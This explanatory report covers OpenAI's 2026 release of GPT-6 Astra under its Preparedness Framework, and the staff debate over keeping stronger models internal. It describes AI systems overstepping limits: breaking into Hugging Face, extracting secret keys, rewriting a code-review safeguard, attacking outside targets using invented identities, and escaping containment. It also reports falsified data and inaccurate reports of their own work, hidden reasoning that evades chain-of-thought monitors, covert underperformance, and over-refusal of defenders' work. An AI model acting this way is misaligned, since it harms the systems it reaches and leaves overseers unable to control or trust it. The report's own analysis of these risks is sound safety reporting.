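Monitoring is also compatible with most safety tests, because a monitor can watch a model without weakening it or making it refuse. It uses computing power that researchers could otherwise use for experiments, but they can lose more to an incident. At an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring ten weeks of work takes as much computing power as two weeks of that work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer.

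## GPT-6 Astra: general release four weeks after a pause

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after admitting that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that its next major model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the top danger level in its Preparedness Framework. It stopped all work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On 3 September it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. Astra was not involved in the break-in. It is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, a rating based on its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

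| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability and pauses Astra work that does not meet its new controls |
| 10 August | OpenAI opens two access tiers for approved security staff |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week training pause, says its largest planned run is still on hold and announces a rewrite of its framework |
| 28 August | A large training run resumes |
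| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | General release |
| 5 November | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber |

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI interrupted several kinds of work, for different reasons and lengths of time. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, including part of Astra's training. OpenAI says this pause came after the Hugging Face incident and that it used the time to isolate its training systems, extend its monitoring and raise its alignment standards. Smaller runs then continued under stricter controls. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

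OpenAI paused some larger runs for longer. These were for future versions of Astra, so the hold slowed those versions and not the one that went on sale. OpenAI restarted the main run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The announcement of 7 August concerned individual uses of Astra inside OpenAI. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. Activities that met the new controls could continue, and the rest had to stop until staff had upgraded them.

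OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the finding delayed it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted at the time that the model's timing was unclear. The release came 27 days after the warning, and ordinary testing would have filled some of those days anyway, so the delay was four weeks at most.

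### The Critical level and the duty to halt

The framework describes two abilities, and a model needs only one of them to count as Critical for cyberattacks.

- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

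GPT-5.6 Sol had reached High, the level below Critical, which covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Under OpenAI's definitions, a High model makes familiar attacks easier and more frequent, while a Critical one creates a threat with no ready precedent, such as a lone attacker who can break into military or industrial systems.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework 11 days after its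 warning about Astra and released the model under the old version.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its rule depends on how one reads it. A complete halt would have stopped all work on Astra, but OpenAI stopped only some. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the level, so the duty began on 1 September, when the safeguards were ready. It could also argue that it specified the standard on 7 August by announcing the new controls. Both arguments fit the text, because the rule lets a company resume development as soon as it has written down what it needs. The requirement that the safeguards work is more demanding, but OpenAI published no pass mark for it.

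### The evidence that Astra had crossed the line

OpenAI's tests focused on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The public benchmark ExploitBench gives a model 41 known V8 flaws, one at a time, with the vulnerable code and the patch but no working exploit. A grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any attempt reaches that last stage.

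Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the model could have seen old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from the following year and used it to take control.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. These results are for Astra as approved defenders can use it, without some of the safeguards that apply to the public.

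Security experts then tested Astra on complete systems. It found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a web file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also linked several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This evidence fits the first condition, but much depends on judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the detailed findings cover browsers, a JavaScript engine and an operating system. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation.

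As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology, as it had earlier models. Astra answered 63 percent of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge correctly, well below the 80 percent that OpenAI had set as a warning line. The score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, so refusals may have hidden some of what Astra knew. Astra did not reach the line on any of the four tests, three of them new, that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement.

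### How OpenAI tested the safeguards

A model this good at hacking can cause harm if a malicious user directs it, or if it attacks something on its own initiative while pursuing an ordinary task. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on both risks.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses disallowed requests in cyber jailbreak tests | 91.5% | 59% |
| Attacks a planted target during very hard hacking tasks | 0% | 56% |
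| Tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has blocked an action | 0% | 5% |
| Works around other barriers, such as "access denied" errors | 19% | 64% |
| Follows improper instructions on a planted message board | 0% | 52% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 |

OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests with attacker models, which write prompts meant to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to train Astra, so Astra could not have learned that attacker's methods in training. But the prompts target Sol's generation of models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage, so the gap between 59 and 91.5 percent probably overstates the improvement against a new attacker.

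With a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, an attacker may also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each of 20 different jailbreaks had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the probability of at least one working would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and in the public product an attacker must also get past classifiers and avoid having the account closed. OpenAI separately tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and Astra did better than earlier models. The test counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt.

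The test with the planted target imitates the July incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the benchmark that its agents had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face. In each task, it hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby part of the testing system, which a model could reach only by attacking something outside its task. Sol mounted a substantial attack in just over half of the runs. Astra never did, and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 percent of runs.

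OpenAI says it did not train Astra on planted targets of this kind, though the training does penalise cheating in general. OpenAI wrote the tests involving the automatic reviewer and the access barriers after Astra's training was over. These are good reasons to think Astra learned something broader than how to pass particular tests.

Astra's zero is still narrow evidence, because the test involved two planted services and an unusual kind of task. OpenAI concedes that the test does not show whether Astra would respect every limit in real use, and six days after the release OpenAI revised the system card to make such caveats more prominent. The test also ran without production safeguards, so Sol's 56 percent does not measure how Sol behaves for customers.

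The simulated coding tasks are closer to everyday work. OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to a certain point and had each model continue from there. It then used a monitor to flag actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. Astra received 34 flags, about one in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce roughly 630.

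### What outside testers found

AISI tested Astra before its release and saw behaviour that OpenAI's planted-target test had missed. It gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation, with no real system within reach. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included writing malicious code for an open-source project, inventing identities to deceive its developers and making useful contributions first to win their trust.

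Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks, which fell to 2 in 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds. Astra often requested permission to act, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

These results are hard to interpret because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it knew to be fake, the finding would be less alarming. But AISI pointed out that models from other developers had mistaken real surroundings for simulations and then attacked them.

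Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41 percent of samples at a high effort setting, and 51 percent at the maximum, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

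### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI relies on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but Astra's written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, lists this decline among the most important facts about the launch.

One cause is that Astra writes less. It often omits the evidence a monitor needs, and it can do more without writing anything down. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem each model can solve without visible reasoning, measuring difficulty by the time a person needs to solve the problem. The figure rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

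Astra can also shape its written reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 61 percent of the time, Sol 16 percent and the older GPT-5.5 less than 2 percent. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

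The clearest danger is to the reliability of the tests. OpenAI told both Sol and Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught Sol almost every time but Astra in fewer than 11 percent of cases. The system card says that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Covert underperformance could not have hidden a higher rating for cyberattacks, because Astra already has the highest rating, Critical. It could matter for biology and self-improvement, where OpenAI's case for weaker restrictions depends on low scores.

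OpenAI has no evidence that Astra does this unprompted. The model also seems unable to hide long, complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a simulated version of OpenAI's systems, a strict monitor that saw both actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses did less well because it sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

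OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respects restrictions more reliably than Sol. This argument is partly circular because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. The planted-target test does not have this weakness, because an attack is visible in the model's actions. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not said what that limit is.

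### Who may use the hacking abilities

OpenAI released one model to everyone and varied how much security work it would do for each group.

| Group | Access |
|---|---|
| General users | Astra with refusals and classifiers against cyberattacks |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk | The same, but Astra refuses a wider range of requests |
| A small group of alpha testers | Advanced security work with Astra from the start |
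| Daybreak Blue | Approved defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches; Astra's advanced abilities after the alpha testers |
| Daybreak Red | More advanced defensive work, and offensive work |

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced its two tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, three days after the warning about Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes what each tier allows. The new model responded to a complaint from many defenders, reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), that the leading models refused too much of their work.

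In September, alpha testers could use Astra for advanced work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue. Nine weeks after the general release, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it presents as an advance in aligned cybersecurity agents. By the end of September, the ordinary version of Astra was also running "dots", OpenAI's always-on personal agents.

Anthropic had given defenders Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public could use a model of that class. OpenAI gave defenders no comparable head start with Astra, and relied on the public version's safeguards to stop people from using its hacking abilities. Yet in October OpenAI was urging governments to use a brief "defender's window", in which AI could give defenders a temporary advantage. Defenders have less need of a head start if the safeguards hold, but a serious jailbreak would let attackers catch up at once.

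The safeguards also interfered with ordinary work. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop harmless tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user can review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task that another company's software runs through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin argued that, without safeguards, the abilities that help defenders could also make attackers more effective.

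### Did the threshold work?

The case for the threshold is that it changed OpenAI's behavior before Astra had harmed anyone. The company acted on a suspicion, as it had in biology a year earlier, and spent weeks upgrading its systems at what it called "great cost". No law required this, and a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily. Axios said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up its general duty to pause.

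The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI would probably have hardened its training systems that summer whatever it found in Astra, and it attributes the two-week pause to the incident. But Fortune quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some measures were a response to the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, added protection for the model's weights, and paused the work that fell short.

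Sceptics can point to how little the framework's top level required in practice. The framework says that Critical models "present severe dangers" and calls for extreme caution, yet OpenAI released its first one two days after confirming the rating. The company had chosen the tests, written the standard for the safeguards and decided that Astra met it. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that a policy without a stated level of assurance is a weak commitment, and this release supports that objection.

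Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the newspaper was right, the company reorganised these staff just before their most important decision.

Outside testers gave the decision some support, but the schedule limited their work. Apollo had only three days, too few to reach a firm conclusion, and AISI could not finish testing how well monitors catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks. A few more weeks of testing might have shown whether the model attacks only targets it believes are fake. OpenAI could have waited for that answer, but the framework did not require it to.

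Events after the release also suggest that the work was unfinished. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run resumed, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again until October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company then used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These containment failures happened during research and do not show that the public version was unsafe, but OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards at both stages.

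No public evidence shows that revenue or rivals determined the date, but OpenAI did face competitive pressure, since Anthropic's Fable 5 had been back on general sale for two months. On balance, the threshold led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but the case gives little evidence that it can block a release. OpenAI slowed down to build protections that it could finish within weeks, and the threshold has not yet been tested on a model whose safeguards would take a year.

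### The rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, and to suit more capable models. Constantin notes that most of the framework dates from 2023. Version 2, from April 2025, is still the latest known version. *Safety*, OpenAI's index of safety posts, lists no new framework up to 9 November. Later that month, OpenAI described its practices for the research, internal-use and release stages, but did not replace the framework.

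A rewrite might include those practices. Astra had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. For the public release, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the model uses tools, with classifiers that can stop a task automatically. OpenAI also wants safety documentation for frontier training runs. The 2025 framework required none of these so specifically.

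Whether OpenAI writes these standards into the framework matters. Under version 2, any employee can report a suspected violation of the policy, OpenAI promises to investigate, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A standard that exists only in a blog post or a system card does not clearly come under those rules, and OpenAI can drop it without issuing a new version of the framework. The most important missing text is the Critical standard. OpenAI has already released a Critical model, but outsiders still cannot look up what a model at that level must pass before release.

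## The unreleased models of late 2026: the case for and against keeping them internal

Five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a major mathematical proof by a stronger, unreleased model. Anthropic was also using an unreleased version of Claude for mathematics. By November, many employees of both companies doubted that the strongest models could ever be safe to release. Neither company has announced a plan to keep those models internal permanently, but staff are debating it.

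### What the unreleased models have done

The public knows these models mainly through mathematics. In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function (the inputs at which it equals zero). The conjecture bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Claude proved that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros behave as conjectured, up from 41.6 percent, but it did not prove the hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) predicted that the same techniques would not lead to a full proof.

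On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

OpenAI's announcement of 8 September was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and about 10,000 copies worked in parallel, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. The copies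 finished about 88 hours after the first ones started.

A month later, OpenAI published many more results from an internal model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports a total of 372 that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them, almost all produced by one agent from one prompt. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), or roughly 11 for every result.

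These results are strong, but they come from a subject where a computer can check the answer. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would behave with access to a company's servers, which is the staff's concern.

### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates told her that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

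The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by evading safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Staff also told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. Several thought their executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

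An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and added that it had already delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies having such models or struggling to make them safe.

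The report is limited as evidence because its sources are anonymous and represent a small part of the two companies' staff. Mills does not identify the models that were hard to control or give test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether "impossible to contain" describes a repeated finding or one alarming run. But the sources' account of the problem is credible, because OpenAI had already published similar findings about hidden underperformance and failed containment. Their prediction that nobody will solve it in time is much harder to assess.

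### Why a model may be unreleased

An unreleased model is not necessarily one that its developer has decided to withhold.

| Reason | Example | What could end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is preparing it for release | The OpenAI model behind the October mathematics results | Safeguards that OpenAI considers adequate |
| The developer built it for research | The model responsible for most of the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI never planned to release it |
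| It did badly in safety tests | GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training, released as a new version |
| It costs too much to offer to customers | No confirmed case | Cheaper computing or a smaller version |
| The developer considers it permanently too dangerous | No confirmed case | Nothing, by definition |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts its model in the first group, because the company was "working to responsibly release" it. Cost does not seem to be the obstacle to release, since the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is already on sale. The Navier–Stokes effort took far more computing. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, which few customers could afford.

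GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company withholding a finished model for safety reasons. OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex in October to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* identifies two of these tests on which it did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions properly.

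These faults are especially dangerous together. A coding agent might change a system it was told to leave alone and then omit the change from its report, so the user would have no reason to look for it.

OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. It may never release GPT-6.1 Astra, but its customers waited only seven weeks after the cancellation for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who doubt that the strongest models can ever be released predict a different outcome, in which further training no longer fixes the faults.

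### Which written rule could keep a model internal?

No current rule at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind permanently bars a model from release because of its capabilities. Every halt or delay the rules require has conditions for ending it. GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of faults in its behaviour, rather than the abilities that OpenAI's thresholds describe. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did cross a new threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI still put it on sale, as its framework allows.

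Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 came closer to barring release. It rated models by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe through a cyberattack or a chemical or biological weapon. Meta would rate a model High if it would significantly help with such an attack but not make it possible by itself. It would then restrict the model to a small group of experts and not release it until further safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta would stop developing a model rated Critical.

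This rule could have kept a model internal indefinitely, because it had no time limit. But much depended on how Meta judged the remaining risk. A company that ran a model on its own servers could argue that classifiers had reduced the risk to moderate. That argument would not work for published weights, so the same model might qualify for one kind of release but not the other. In April 2026, Meta replaced the 2025 policy with an updated one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

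A rule for this purpose would have to specify what evidence permits release and still apply if rivals release similar models. It would also need to limit what staff can do with the model in the meantime. Otherwise, a company could obey the rule for years while a model it considers too dangerous for customers has unrestricted access to the company's code.

### Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing

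Safe Superintelligence's business plan was to withhold its models until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. He told Bloomberg that a safe superintelligence would be its first product and that it would do nothing else until then. The founders argued that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

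Investors accepted the plan and, though the company had no product, gave it $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. Gross left in mid-2025 and Sutskever became chief executive.

By November 2025 Sutskever, who had built a company around keeping its models internal, was less certain about that approach. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that going straight to superintelligence was still the default plan, but that he might change it if the work took a long time. He also saw value in letting people experience powerful AI, because he thought they would not take it seriously until they saw it.

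OpenAI and Anthropic would find Safe Superintelligence's plan hard to copy because they have customers who expect new models and commitments that depend on selling them. Safe Superintelligence has no customers to lose and needs only enough money for research. Even so, its plan removes only the pressure to launch early. The company's investors still expect a return eventually, and until then the public learns very little about what it has built.

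### The options staff are debating

*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises three options from the Axios report: keep future frontier models internal, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

Under the first option, a company would keep building stronger models and using them for its own research, coding and safety work. Customers would get only weaker models, but these would still improve because the company could use the internal models to help train them.

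The second option lets customers benefit from a model without using it freely. A mathematics service, for example, could accept a problem and return a proof checked by Lean, but customers could not ask the model for an exploit. OpenAI did something similar in October when it published proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning without giving outsiders the model.

Such products are safest where someone can check the output without trusting the model. This is possible for a proof in Lean but usually not for a large computer program, because a deceptive model could hide a flaw in code that passes every test. Drug design is harder still, since the same skill could produce a toxin, and only laboratory work shows what a molecule does. Enterprise work, which Mills lists among the possible fields, covers so many tasks that a product for it might not be narrow.

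Stopping training would prevent companies from building new models they might lose control of, but existing models would stay in use, including those that staff already find hard to control. One company could stop alone, but its rivals would catch up, so most serious proposals involve limits for every developer.

### What internal use prevents

The main argument for keeping a model internal is that criminals and hostile states cannot misuse it unless they steal it or recruit an insider. The safeguards on a public model have to withstand millions of users, and a universal jailbreak can spread among them within hours. An internal model's users are at most the few thousand people on the company's staff, whom it can train, supervise and dismiss.

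Rivals also learn less, because they can't train their own models on the unreleased model's answers, a technique called distillation. A careless developer would then take longer to reach the same abilities, which gives everyone more time to prepare. This protection is incomplete, because published results still show what is possible. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven problems for which a mathematics institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

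The other benefit of keeping a model internal is time to fix its faults. In the seven weeks between cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing its successor, OpenAI could work on the faults without thousands of businesses relying on the model. If a fault takes years to fix, a company that has not sold the model can wait without taking anything away from its customers.

### Objections and replies

**A misaligned model is dangerous inside the company.** The Hugging Face intrusion happened during internal research, and staff often give internal models access to source code and computing clusters that customers can't reach. Supporters of keeping models internal reply that a company can monitor its own use more closely than customers' use and shut it down faster, and that release would add new dangers without removing this one.

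Both points can be right, and a simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *I* be the yearly chance of a serious incident from internal use, *M* the chance from misuse by outsiders, and *P* the chance that the model does serious harm on its own while working for customers. If these are small, release carries a total risk of about *I* + *M* + *P*. Keeping the model internal removes *M* and *P*, but the company may then use it more heavily itself, which multiplies the internal risk by some factor *k*. Internal-only use is safer when

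*k* < 1 + (*M* + *P*) / *I*

If *I* is 2 percent, *M* is 3 percent and *P* is 1 percent (all invented figures), keeping the model internal is safer unless doing so more than triples the internal risk. If the model is badly misaligned and *I* is 8 percent instead, with *M* and *P* unchanged, an increase of just over half is enough to make internal-only use worse. Keeping a model internal therefore works best when the model is well behaved but easy to misuse, and the staff in the Axios report fear they have the opposite.

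**AI research could speed up out of public view.** A developer that keeps a model internal can use the computing that would have served customers for research, and the model can help build a stronger one. After several such rounds, the gap between public and private models could be very large, and governments might not know. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on internal deployment, but OpenAI published the card when the models went on sale, and a model that is never sold may not get one.

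Defenders of internal use can reply that companies could publish such reports without releasing the model, and that Anthropic's Risk Reports and California's law already require some disclosure. Prompt and complete reports would answer much of the objection, but OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt that companies would provide them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

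**A few firms would gain too much power.** The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how this could happen. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, using publicly available models from both companies. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September, started its agents, and had its own proof four days later. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his Codex sessions. He says the company told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

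OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published rather than simply take the credit. But a company with a much stronger private model could get ahead of a drug maker or a software firm in the same way, and would have no obligation to wait. Supporters of internal use might answer that publishing results spreads the benefits, but this depends on the company's generosity. They might add that a company also controls who can use a model it has released through its own servers. This is true, but paying customers can at least use a released model for purposes the company did not choose.

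**Defenders would lack the best tools.** If a rival or a criminal group obtains a similar model, the people who protect hospitals and power grids will have to defend them with weaker ones. The developer could preserve much of the benefit to defenders in two ways. It could search important software itself and send maintainers the flaws and patches, but this would require it to understand thousands of unfamiliar systems. It could also give vetted defenders restricted access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, though the model would then no longer be internal-only.

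Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such a decision alone. His objection applies to each of these options, because the company would still judge its own model, choose who benefits from it and decide when the restriction ends.

### What withholding would cost

OpenAI's finances show why executives might resist keeping models internal. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. According to The Next Web, it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2 for every dollar it earned.

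If OpenAI kept its next model internal, it could still sell its current ones, but it would lose revenue from customers who left for a better rival and from missed growth. If customers worth 10 percent of revenue left, OpenAI would lose $5 billion in revenue a year, or $1.25 billion a quarter. That would increase its quarterly loss by about 11 percent if its costs stayed the same. If customers worth 40 percent left, the quarterly loss would rise by $5 billion, or almost half. Both percentages are hypothetical, and savings from serving fewer customers would offset some of the lost revenue.

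The true share depends mainly on what rivals do. Many customers might leave if OpenAI alone held back its models, but few would have anywhere better to go if Anthropic and Google did the same. Jackson notes that after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing at about the same time, although the company describes it as growing rapidly. There is no evidence that the cancellation caused revenue to stop growing.

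Investors add to the pressure. They have financed OpenAI's losses expecting much larger sales, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since it listed on the Nasdaq. Jackson sees signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He cites this against the suspicion that OpenAI cancelled the model for publicity, since the company would have known that the news might hurt it.

### Can research gains replace lost sales?

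A strong internal model is valuable to its developer even without customers. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. If OpenAI had 2,000 such researchers (an invented number), their use would be worth $1.2 billion a year at those prices, or 2.4 percent of its annualised revenue.

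List prices may greatly understate the benefit. If internal models helped OpenAI finish its next product six months early, the extra sales could be worth many billions, but only if OpenAI released that product. A company can recover the cost of withholding one generation of models by releasing the next, but not if it withholds every generation.

A company that kept its models internal permanently would have to earn money by selling what the models produce. Mathematical results would earn little, since a Millennium Prize is worth $1 million, which is trivial beside OpenAI's losses. New drugs and materials could be worth far more, but they take years to test. A company could also use its models to write software or run businesses that compete with its former customers. That might well replace the lost sales, but it would make the concern about concentrated power much more serious. Narrow products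 look like the most commercially realistic compromise because they bring in revenue soon and leave other firms in business.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually examined models shortly before launch, so they might never see a model that has no launch date. Since October 2026, both companies have agreed to let some evaluators work inside them, which could allow those evaluators to test such models.

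| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

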